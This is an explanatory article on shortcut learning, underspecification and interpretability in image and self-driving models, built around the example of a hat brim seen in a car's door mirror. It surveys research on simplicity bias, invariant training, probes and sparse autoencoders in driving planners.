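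In a larger test, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on ordinary test images. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the spread between copies was more than 20 times as wide. Pairs of copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of a set showing objects in unusual settings. Bigger models first trained on a much larger collection scored higher on all these tests, but they still disagreed on 6% of the ordinary images and 25% of those in unusual settings. Ten copies of a medical model for detecting eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

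They distinguish this from structural failure, in which the training data favour the wrong cue. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots, as any model that fit its training data well would have done.

The hat example involves both problems. The link between hats and erratic driving is structural, because it exists in the first city's recordings and learning it improves the score of any copy of the model. Whether a copy detects hats or dark curves may be underspecified. If nearly all the hats in the recordings are dark and few headrests look like brims, the two detectors score almost the same, and the random seed could determine which one a copy learns. A company could then test one copy with straw hats, retrain with a new seed, and ship the new copy even though the test result no longer applied.

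### A preference for simple cues

When several cues are equally good, networks tend to settle on the simplest, a tendency known as simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images with a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph of a vehicle in the other. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough for a perfect score. After training, shuffling the digits among the test images reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made no difference.

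In synthetic data, a cue's simplicity can be measured by how few straight pieces its dividing line needs. Networks trained on such data relied on the simplest cue even when it was right at most 95% of the time and the more complex cues were always right. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports a similar reliance on the digits that persisted with longer training.

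The networks may not have ignored the vehicles entirely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the same test, examines the most important components inside the trained networks, and finds that the networks do respond to the photographs. A probe might therefore find that a driving model represents age even if its braking depends only on brims.

A brim in a mirror is a small patch of high contrast, while age has to be read from hair, skin and posture. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for when the easy cue wins, in a model with just two inputs. Let β_c be the strength of the reliable cue and β_s the strength of the shortcut, and let α be the share of examples in which the shortcut points the right way. The shortcut wins if

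β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

A model therefore relies more on a shortcut that is right 90% of the time than on the reliable cue once the shortcut is more than 1.25 times as strong. The paper's experiments with a linear model support this, though that model has only two inputs and is much simpler than a network that drives.

The training algorithm also affects which cues a model learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, the classic method of adjusting weights, with Muon, a newer method that learns cues more evenly. The researchers marked images of digits with a pixel that indicated the label. While the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant cue, so the classic method's bias toward the dominant cue helped, but when they made the pixel brighter, the same bias hurt and Muon performed better.

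Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference in terms of description length. On their account a network behaves as if it were looking for the shortest total description of its training data:

total = bits to describe the model + N × bits per example that the model leaves unexplained

N is the number of examples. When N is small, the first term dominates and a crude cue gives the shortest total description. As N grows, the bits saved by a more complicated model eventually exceed the extra bits needed to describe it. In the first city, knowing a driver's age saves about 0.0064 bits per driver in describing who is erratic, and knowing about the hat saves 0.0021. If an age detector took 10,000 more bits to describe than a brim detector (an invented figure), it would give the shorter total description after about 2.3 million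 drivers.

The theory was tested on handwritten digits whose colour served as a shortcut, and on others with small watermarks that differed between groups of images. Networks switched cues at close to the predicted amounts of data, with a correlation of 0.976 between prediction and result. With more data, networks trained on the coloured digits switched from using colour to using the digit's shape. Those trained on the watermarked digits eventually switched from shape to the watermarks, which were more predictive but specific to the groups in the training data.

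Because of this second move, more recordings may not fix the hat problem. With enough footage from both cities, the error-minimising model might learn to recognise each city by its trees or road signs and apply a different hat rule in each. It would do well in both, but its behaviour in a third city would depend on which of the two that city resembled. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining on varied data makes robust solutions easier to reach. They assume that the competing solutions use separate cues, whereas real networks often blend them.

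### Training in several places

If a cue works in one place but not in another, an obvious remedy is to keep only the cues that work everywhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels by looking for green pasture or beige desert. The paper's method divides the training data by environment and searches for a representation of the images for which the same final classifier is best in every environment.

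In the two-city example, the best prediction for a driver in a hat is 5.4% in one city and 2.7% in the other, while for an old driver it is 8% in both. A learner restricted to rules that are best in both cities would therefore have to ignore hats and use age. If the learner were instead trained only to minimise error in those cities, and had imperfect information about age, it would lower its error by using hats as well.

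*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses when the method succeeds. It separates features with a fixed relation to the answer from "environmental" features, whose relation to the answer changes between environments, such as cities. In the linear case, even with unlimited data from each environment, the method finds the right solution only if there are more training environments than environmental features. Two cities would be enough if only hats changed between them. But vegetation, road paint, number plates and the angle of the sun also change, and each may be correlated with some way of driving. With too few environments, a model that uses only environmental features can have a lower training error than the ideal model.

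Their result for non-linear models is worse, because such a model can look almost identical to the ideal one on the training data and still rely on environmental features in places that differ enough from those in training. If a correlation reverses there, accuracy can fall to almost zero. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) adds that the practical version of the method can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and can then do worse than ordinary training.

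Engineers also have to choose the right training environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an unreliable feature looks invariant if its correlation with the outcome holds in every training environment. For example, if all the training data came from ten cloudy cities where only old people wear hats, a hat would look like a reliable sign of old age.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared eight methods designed for unfamiliar conditions with carefully tuned ordinary training, which matched or beat them. *ERM++* (2023) improved ordinary training further, mainly through better use of the data and better starting weights, and outperformed the specialised methods. Both papers tested image classifiers rather than driving models. For the hat example, their results suggest collecting footage from a sunny city, where more people wear hats, before trying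 a more sophisticated training objective.

### What an adaptable system must have learned

Some theorists infer what a system must have learned from how well it copes with change. The good regulator theorem, a result from 1970, proves much less than is often claimed. It is often cited as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it, but a controller that does the same thing in every situation can satisfy the theorem.

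*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a stronger result. Its agent observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a score. Someone then intervenes on one or more variables in the environment, for example by giving every driver a hat or making every driver ten years older. The agent is told what changed but cannot retrain. Its regret is the best possible expected score minus its own.

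If the agent has zero regret after every such intervention and every random mixture of them, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect its score. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret. The theorem holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions are finely balanced ones.

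The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose that slowing down is worthwhile when the risk is above 4%, and that the car cannot detect the age of the driver ahead. An experimenter makes that driver old with probability q and young otherwise. The risk is 2% + 6% × q, so a perfect agent starts slowing when q passes one third. Observing that switch gives one equation linking age to erratic driving. Other mixtures give further equations, and together the equations determine the whole causal structure.

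Ordinary recordings usually cannot show what causes what. The first city's figures for hats and erratic driving would fit equally well if hats made people drive badly, but that explanation leads to a different prediction about a day when a shop gives away free hats. Richens and Everitt describe adapting as containing a hidden causal discovery problem, which a model cannot solve if its training data fit more than one causal structure.

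Driving falls outside the theorem as stated, because it covers only decisions that do not affect the environment variables that determine the score. Braking plainly affects the other cars. The two researchers expect that the proof can be extended. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do allow actions to have consequences, but they study new goals rather than new environments. Their agent can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n steps, and its success rate is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Its choices then reveal the probability P of each transition from one state to the next, with an error of at most

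√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The limit is loose for rare events. For an agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, the recovered probability of a transition could be off by 4 percentage points if the true probability is 8%, and by 2 points if it is 2%. Such an agent would hardly need to distinguish old drivers from young ones. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimises only for the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any transition probabilities.

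Their proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, which no car does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also extends it, using a different method that assumes good performance only on average. He treats prediction as a series of bets. If two histories end in the same view but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent that does well must remember which history it has seen. A car that has seen the driver ahead drift twice would have to remember this after the drifting stopped, if the tests included bets that depended on it.

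In the hat example, whether an agent must distinguish old drivers from young ones depends on the kind of bet it is offered. If it bets at even odds on whether the next driver will be erratic, it should always bet no, because both 8% and 2% are far below a half, and it can do this perfectly without telling the two groups apart. It would need to tell them apart to choose well between betting that the driver will be erratic and taking a lottery ticket with a 5% chance of winning, because 5% lies between the two probabilities. Nayebi proves that a range of such thresholds is enough to recover the probabilities. He also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tests never require.

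A company that tries a driving model in five new cities has tested five shifts, but the 2024 theorem requires good performance under the full set of shifts. If old people are the main hat-wearers in all five cities, a model that relies on hats will pass in all of them. If one city is sunny, so that younger people wear hats too, and the model still does well, it may have learned that age matters and hats do not, or it may have learned a separate rule for places with palm trees. Richens and Everitt expect that success across a smaller set of shifts still requires some causal knowledge, but they do not work out how much. The theorems imply that a model without the right causal knowledge will do badly under some shift in the full set, but not which shift, or how many cities an engineer would have to visit to find it.

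## Object categories inside general vision models

Many driving models learn to process images from more than driving footage. *Driving on Registers* (2026) notes that end-to-end planners often take their image features from large pretrained networks such as EVA and DINO. Gagvani and colleagues froze the pretrained front end of the planner they studied. *The Constant Eye* (2026) describes replacing the image-processing parts of three planners with frozen features from DINOv3, a vision network from Meta. *S2Planner* (2026) also builds on DINOv3 and reports that the network was trained on 1.7 billion images without manual labels.

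A pretraining collection that large must contain many hats, most of them bigger and better lit than a hat in a door mirror. If the pretrained network produces similar activity for felt, straw and woollen hats, a driving model built on it starts with that grouping and only has to connect it with braking. If the network responds only to dark curves, training on footage from one town probably won't correct this, and can't if its weights are frozen. What a driving model can recognise therefore depends largely on what the general vision network already represents.

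### Detectors for parts and wholes

Early researchers looked for categories in single units. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues introduced a method called Network Dissection, for which they collected images where people had outlined and named objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit in a trained network, they marked the places where its activity was in the top 0.5% of its range, and compared those places with the outlines for each concept:

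overlap = area both marked and outlined / area either marked or outlined

Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if the overlap was above 0.04, which is lenient. If a unit marked 100 pixels and hats covered 100, the two areas would need to share only eight pixels for the unit to count as a hat detector. Still, many units qualified as detectors for objects that nobody had labelled during training, including units in networks that had learned only to name scenes such as kitchens and ski resorts. In a 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues also switched units off. Removing the 20 units that mattered most for ski resorts reduced the network's accuracy on ski resorts almost to chance but barely reduced its accuracy on other scenes, so the network was using those units to recognise ski resorts.

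In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues traced how one unit in the network InceptionV1 detects cars. The network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The unit receives input from units in the previous layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels, and the weights on these inputs depend on position. Windows increase the unit's activity if they are in the upper part of its field of view and reduce it if they are in the lower part, while wheels do the reverse.

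A detector like this is less likely to respond to the wrong object than one for dark curves, because it needs the right parts in roughly the right places. A similar hat detector might require a crown above a brim and a face below it. But in the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads its car signal over several units that respond mainly to dogs. Anyone who examined only those units would have labelled them "dog" and missed that they also carry information about cars.

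### Which patches belong together

DINO and its successors are vision transformers. A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of small squares, called patches, and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Each layer then uses a step called attention to update every patch's embedding with information from the other patches. This design has no built-in information about the boundaries between objects.

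Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether the networks learn it anyway. They trained a probe to take the embeddings x and y of two patches and estimate the probability that both belong to the same object:

P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

W is a table of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Because the probe multiplies the two embeddings, its output can depend on how they match. A simpler probe that only added the numbers from each patch did much worse.

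Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2-Large, about 64% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score. It reached 84.2% on a network trained with ImageNet's labels, 82.9% on CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to captions, and only 76.3% on MAE, which learned by filling in hidden patches. These are all vision transformers, so the ability to tell whether two patches belong to the same object seems to come from the training rather than the design. The low score on MAE also suggests that the probe was relying on information already in the models, since a probe that computed the answer independently should have succeeded there too.

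Li and colleagues then made a harder picture containing two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The early layers of DINOv2 grouped patches whose surfaces looked alike, such as red ones. In the middle layers, the probe could separate the individual cars. Towards the top, it increasingly treated all the red cars as one thing. The same network therefore contains something like a colour match, an individual object and a category at different depths. What a driving model inherits may depend on which layer its engineers take the features from.

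High accuracy could still come from something less interesting than objects, because two patches of one object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probability of grouping two patches of the same object changes with the distance d between them, and fitted the curve

P(d) = a × e^(−d/λ) + c

For DINOv3 on COCO, a standard set of photographs with outlined objects, the length scale λ was about 5.5 patches and the floor c was about 0.43. The probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart. On another set of images, accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for the smallest objects to 61.6% for the largest. As Singal says, the decline with distance is roughly what one would expect, because neighbouring patches look alike. The floor is more informative because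 it seems to reflect the object's class. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, and a simple measure of patch similarity explained less than half of that gap.

So the networks have learned something about objects, but it is patchier than a person's sense of object boundaries. Singal also found that the probe grouped a part with its whole, such as a handle with a mug, as readily as it grouped two patches of the whole. It might likewise group a worn hat with the head beneath it, or it might treat the hat as a separate object, and an experiment on mugs cannot settle which. Image generators are known to have trouble with worn items. Li and colleagues mention pictures in which a dog and a cat both wear sunglasses and a sun-hat because the generator failed to match the items to the right animal. This is a failure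 to combine contents, the last of the four tests for representing a hat.

DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide, and a hat brim seen in another car's mirror might fit inside one of them. There would then be no second patch of hat to group it with, and the evidence on binding would have little bearing on this case.

### What a probe can establish

John Hewitt and Percy Liang turned the precaution of shuffling a probe's labels into a score in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They worked on language, where a typical probe tries to predict from a network's activity whether a word is a noun or a verb. In their control task, each distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. The score is the difference:

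selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The same check could be applied to a probe for hats. In an invented example, the probe detects hats in 92% of test images, but the images come from a few hundred drivers who also appeared in its training set. An engineer could give each driver a random label, A or B, and train a second probe of the same kind on those labels. If the second probe scored 88%, selectivity would be only 4 points, and the first probe might have detected hats by learning which drivers wore them. If the second probe scored 55%, the 92% would be much stronger evidence of a hat category. Low selectivity doesn't prove that the category is absent, but, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, it leaves open whether the probe has relied on something irrelevant.

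Hewitt and Liang found that linear and bilinear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy at labelling parts of speech. Li and colleagues' probe is bilinear, which counts slightly in its favour. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the random-label check's assumption that the network contributes nothing when the labels are random. It reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, about 20 points below its score on the real ones, although the paper's other tests had suggested that this probe could learn very little by itself.

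To test whether DINOv2 also uses its information about objects, Li and colleagues took the part of each embedding that their probe relied on and shuffled it among the patches. They then retrained a simple classifier to label the regions of a picture. Its overlap with the correct regions fell from 44.1% to 39.2%, and for outlining individual objects it fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. The network also did worse at the task it was trained on, with its error measure rising from 0.618 to 0.675. This suggests that the network uses this information, though Li and colleagues do not claim a causal link to performance on later tasks. Knowing where objects are also clearly helps with labelling regions, but it may not help with braking.

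### Comparing the categories with people's

A network could sort the world into stable groups that no person would recognise. Psychologists compare groupings with the odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three pictures and picks the one that belongs least. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compares 4.7 million such choices by people, covering 1,854 kinds of object, with 20 million generated from VGG-16, an older image classifier. To generate each choice, the researchers found the two pictures that produced the most similar activity inside the network and counted the third as the odd one out. They then looked for the smallest set of dimensions that would predict each set of choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network.

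Many of the network's dimensions were easy to name, such as food, technology, roundness or greenness. However, two experts judged that most of the human dimensions concerned what things are, while far more of the network's concerned how things look, or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same pattern. Dimensions with similar names were also less consistent in the network than in people. Someone who saw only the highest-scoring pictures for a dimension could easily give it a label that made it seem more consistent than it was.

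*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) found that the size of the mismatch between machine and human representations depends on the kind of comparison. The study used triplets of images at three levels of abstraction, and random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Kind of comparison | Range for most of the original networks | Agreement among people |
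|---|---|---|
| Between broadly different categories | 36.1% to 57.4% | 61.9% |
| Fine distinctions inside one category | 46.0% to 57.7% | 65.9% |
| At the boundary of a category | 82.0% to 93.7% | 89.2% |

The bottom row gives the range for classifiers and for networks trained on pictures with text; a captioning network scored 70.4%. On broad comparisons, the worst network, a standard classifier, was barely better than guessing. The best was DINOv2, the predecessor of the network used in several of the driving planners. The networks matched people most closely in deciding what belongs in a category, the ability that matters most for telling hats from headrests. They matched people much less closely in grouping related categories, such as hats with scarves and lizards with dogs. The standard classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their similar texture,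 colour or background.

Muttenthaler and colleagues largely corrected this. They adjusted one large network to predict human choices, used it to label many more triplets, and fine-tuned other networks on the labels. Agreement on the broad comparisons rose to between 65.7% and 68.6%, which is higher than the agreement among individual people because the target was the majority's answer. The adjusted networks also did better on unfamiliar images, gaining up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because classifiers often misclassify them. Pretraining on images therefore does not by itself guarantee that a network arranges categories as people do, and doing so has some practical use.

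A good match with human similarity judgements is limited evidence that a network has learned object categories, however. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks to sort pictures into eight broad groups. These networks matched human similarity judgements better than CLIP, DINOv3 or any other model in the comparison, and better than a 1,000-class version of the same network on 82% of the object types. Yet a network trained on eight groups would be a poor choice for telling a bowler from a beret. A network can evidently score well on this measure by separating animals from food and vehicles, without having a usable category of hats. The improvement over the 1,000-class network was smallest for body parts and clothing.

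In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) asked 45 models to sort 80 filled silhouettes, which have an outline but no texture or inner detail, into 16 categories. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the ten people who had done the same task, but for only four of those 34 did the items they got wrong overlap with people's as much as people's overlapped with one another's. The best of the four was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. CLIP came close to the human level in both accuracy and overlap of errors, while SigLIP, which was trained similarly, was more accurate than people but shared little of their pattern of errors. The results show that current models can recognise objects by outline alone, though most evidently draw the boundaries between categories somewhat differently from people.

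### Texture and local shape

For several years the best-known evidence against human-like categories was a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. They used software to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair, and had people and image classifiers label the results. People mostly labelled the images by shape, while the classifiers, which were convolutional networks (an older design than the transformer), mostly labelled them by texture. If that held generally, a network might label something a hat mainly because it has the texture of felt.

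Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the experiment was skewed. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so the images contained far more texture than shape, and the texture included some outline and colour. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. And a network that prefers texture when it conflicts with shape may not depend on texture in ordinary pictures.

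Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt shape, smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, or turned them greyscale to remove colour. Twenty people and twelve networks then sorted the altered pictures into 16 categories. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each kept, as a share.

| | Shape, 3 × 3 tiles | Shape, 6 × 6 tiles | Texture | Colour |
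|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet50 is a convolutional network, a type that Geirhos and colleagues had called texture-biased. Removing texture from the pictures lowered its accuracy by a fifth, but cutting them into small tiles lowered it by almost three quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of small parts. Better training reduced this dependence considerably, and CLIP's profile was close to the human one.

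Even with this correction, the hat remains a concern, because the curve of a brim is a local shape and a network that depends on local shape might also respond to a headrest. The result for CLIP is more encouraging, but the test has limits. Shuffling the tiles also creates hard edges between them, and some networks may cope because their training included similar distortions. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. A front end that engineers continue to train on road footage might therefore come to rely on different features than it did on general photographs.

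### Fragments that mean nothing to people

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues at MIT (2020) took pictures that a network classified correctly and repeatedly masked the pixels that mattered least to its answer, until only a small set remained. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, the networks were still at least 99% confident when fewer than 5% of the pixels were left on average, about 50 scattered dots in which people could make out nothing relevant. On ImageNet, the remaining pixels often lay along the border of the picture. *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, an account from MIT's computer science department (MIT EECS), adds that a network classified traffic lights and street signs from backgrounds, edges or patterns in the sky.

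Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation. It differs from the adversarial examples discussed earlier because the remaining pixels are unaltered. The dots also contained useful information, since new networks trained on nothing else did nearly as well on test pictures reduced in the same way.

The method searches for pixels that are sufficient for an answer, and a network may have several sufficient sets in one picture, including the obvious one, so the result doesn't show that the networks normally look at 50 dots and ignore the rest. The dots were also specific to the network that produced them. One network classified its own reduced pictures with 94.8% accuracy, but a second copy of the same design, trained separately, reached only 25.8% on them. Because the first network's answer guided the choice of dots, part of what the new networks learned may have been how that network classified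 pictures. The experiment does show that high confidence in "hat" is no evidence that a hat, or anything a person would call part of one, produced the answer.

The account from MIT suggests using the method as a safety check. An engineer could find the smallest part of an image that a car's network needs to report a stop sign, and worry if that part turned out to be a tree branch. In the hat example, the engineer would hope to find a crown and a brim rather than a strip of mirror frame.

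### Objects in the wrong place

Networks also use an object's surroundings. *Noise or Signal* (2020) measured this by pasting objects onto new backgrounds and comparing accuracy on backgrounds from pictures of the same class with accuracy on random backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) varied the degree of mismatch. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, filled in the holes, and pasted in other objects, ranging from ones closely related to the original to unrelated ones.

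Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models, by 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest pairings to the most remote. CLIP followed the same pattern, so training with captions had not removed the dependence. Accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower for objects on plain backgrounds than for the original pictures. Shown only the background, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. The networks rely mainly on the object itself, but the setting also has a considerable effect. A hat brim in a door mirror is in a very different setting from the heads and shop shelves where hats usually appear in photographs.

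Distance here is based on how image classifiers arrange classes. The curve looked different when Bersch and colleagues used a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings instead. Some backgrounds, more often human-made scenes than natural ones, even made distant objects easier to recognise. Roads are human-made scenes, so the average figures may not apply to them.

Bersch and colleagues also examined how errors arose inside one vision transformer. Its final answer depends only on an extra token that gathers information from all the image patches. In most of the additional errors at greater distances, few patches carried any evidence of the object. In other cases, many patches individually indicated the right answer, but the extra token did not reflect them and the network answered incorrectly. A procedure that re-ranked the answers using the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the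 images used to develop it. It corrected about nine of these errors for every correct answer it made wrong.

A probe on the patches would have correctly detected the object, even though the network's answer did not reflect it. Driving planners have a similar bottleneck. The design in *Driving on Registers* compresses the output of its vision network into a small number of tokens before planning. A pretrained front end could detect the hat in the mirror, but that information might never reach the planner.

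## Features found inside driving models

Researchers have to look inside the planner to find out whether information about the hat in the mirror reaches it. They could train a probe for hats, but a probe detects only the concept it was trained on, and few engineers would think to train one for hats. Three studies from 2026 used methods that don't require choosing concepts in advance. These methods break a driving model's internal activity into features, and the researchers then try to work out what each feature responds to and how it affects the driving.

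### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a network holds a list of numbers at any moment, called its activity. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because a network can store more patterns than it has units by spreading each pattern over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo this mixing by rewriting the activity as a sum of a few features from a larger collection, called a dictionary.

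Imagine a layer with only two units and a dictionary of three features, each of them a direction in the layer's activity:

- "red light" = (1, 0)
- "car ahead" = (0, 1)
- "brim" = (0.6, 0.8)

An activity of (3, 4) equals both 3 × "red light" + 4 × "car ahead" and 5 × "brim". Both descriptions are exact, but the autoencoder would tend to use "brim" because training favours descriptions with few active features. This preference assumes that a network can represent many things, but only a few are present in any one scene. The resulting description is sometimes wrong, as it would be if the camera was facing a car at a red light and there was no brim in the scene.

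Gagvani and colleagues use a version with two steps:

z = ReLU(TopK(W x, k))

x̂ = D z

Here x is the layer's activity after rescaling. The learned weights W give each feature a score, TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The result, z, is a list of feature strengths, most of them zero. D contains the direction of each feature, and multiplying D by z adds up the directions of the active features to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W and D to minimise the squared difference between x and x̂. It uses no labels and leaves the driving model unchanged.

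People name features after finding them, usually by collecting the scenes in which a feature is strongest and looking for something they share. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, also trace a feature's influence back to the camera image as a heat map. They warn that these maps can mislead, since a feature may respond to the weather, to the layout of the whole scene, or to everything except a particular object. They also remove inputs to see which features change. When they removed the rear camera from a planner called iPad, no feature changed, which suggests that the planner had learned to ignore that camera.

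To find out what a feature does, researchers change its strength in z, rebuild the activity, and run the rest of the driving model on it. In the example above, changing "brim" from 5 to 0 turns (3, 4) into (0, 0). If the model then brakes less, the feature was contributing to the braking. But if the activity came from a car at a red light, the edit removed the activity for both the car and the light, and it would be wrong to conclude that the model brakes for brims.

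### A planner with one camera

Gagvani and colleagues' planner passes everything through one list of 384 numbers, which they call the query. The query starts with only the route instruction and four seconds of the car's motion. The planner then adds information from the image in four rounds before generating its 50 possible paths. All image information that affects the plan must pass through the query, so it is a good place to look for the features the planner uses.

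They trained an autoencoder on the query after each round. It had 384 features, of which up to 24 could be active at once. For the last round, they grouped the features that tended to be active in the same scenes, which produced four main groups. One was most active in slow or stationary scenes on a straight route, another was most active in fast scenes on a straight route, and the other two were associated with left and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route instruction 98.3% of the time.

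This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the route instruction was one of the planner's inputs. The instruction also reveals part of what the planner has to predict. In *WOD-E2E*, the paper that introduced the Waymo recordings used for this planner, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) derived each instruction from the route the car actually took over the next ten seconds, and the planner has to predict the first five. The groups were right for 99.8% of straight scenes, 92.9% of left turns and 86.4% of right turns, which can average 98.3% only if between 78% and 89% of scenes were straight. Always guessing "straight" would have been right that often. The result is a useful check that the autoencoder can recover something already known to be in the query, but it is little evidence of what the planner has learned to see.

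A better test separates the effect of the image from the effects of the other inputs. Gagvani and colleagues ran each of 9,000 images with three route instructions and two artificial motion histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving at about 6 metres per second. They then divided the variation in the features among these inputs.

| Source of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
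| Route instruction alone | 26.1% |
| Car's own motion alone | 24.0% |
| Instruction and motion combined | 16.9% |
| Combinations that include the image | 18.5% |

The combined terms measure how much the effect of one input depends on another. For example, a red light might change the features more when the car is moving. Including these terms, the image plays some part in about a third of the variation, so the features clearly contain some information from the camera. The other two thirds come from the instruction and the car's own motion. The exact shares depend on the test conditions. If the two motion histories had been more alike, the image's share would have been larger.

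The researchers edited images to see how the features would change. An object detector listed what was in each scene, a model that handles both images and text proposed one suitable change, and an image editor made it. From 1,000 scenes, this produced 615 edited images, including 193 in which a green traffic light became red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. The instruction and motion history stayed the same, so any change in the features had to come from the image. In one example, turning the light red strongly changed a few features and replaced a forward path with a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path.

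Some of the edits failed. While adding one stop sign, the editor warped the scene and deleted parked cars. In another image, the new stop sign was clear, but the planned path became only slightly shorter.

If a feature that strengthens at a red light is part of the reason the car stops, strengthening it by hand should make the car brake. Gagvani and colleagues checked this for the features that responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians. The direction of a feature's response agreed with the direction of its effect on braking in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to these objects explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. They call the match moderate, but it seems weaker than that. The whole planner stops at many red lights, but the features that respond to the light mostly do not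 explain the braking individually.

Feature 137, the most reliable braking feature, shows how hard it is to name features. Strengthening it increased braking in all 64 test scenes, but it belongs to the group that is most active on fast, straight roads, where the planner brakes slightly less than average. A researcher might name it "open road" from its top scenes or "brake" from its effect. It may track speed, which matters in both cases. More generally, a feature's correlation with braking in ordinary scenes predicted the direction of its effect 56.7% of the time. For path curvature, the figure was 40.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

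### Whether this planner could see the hat

Simple geometry suggests that a hat in a mirror would be very hard for this planner to detect. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) reports that images from Waymo's front camera in an earlier dataset are 1,920 pixels wide and 1,280 pixels high, and cover 50.4 degrees from side to side. Xu and colleagues describe the camera layout for the newer recordings as similar, so the same figures probably apply.

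Gagvani and colleagues shrink each image and keep a central square of 512 by 512 pixels. If the shrinking preserves the image's proportions, an object w metres wide at a distance of d metres covers

pixels = 816 × w / d

The 816 is (960 / tan 25.2°) × 0.4, where 25.2° comes from the camera's angle and 0.4 accounts for the shrinking. The table gives the results for a door mirror 20 cm wide and a hat brim that takes up 3 cm of the mirror's height.

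| Distance from camera to mirror | Typical situation | Width of mirror | Depth of brim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | Waiting in a queue | 20 pixels | 3 pixels |
| 15 m | Crawling in traffic | 11 pixels | 1.6 pixels |
| 33 m | Following at 50 km/h, two seconds behind | 5 pixels | 0.7 pixels |

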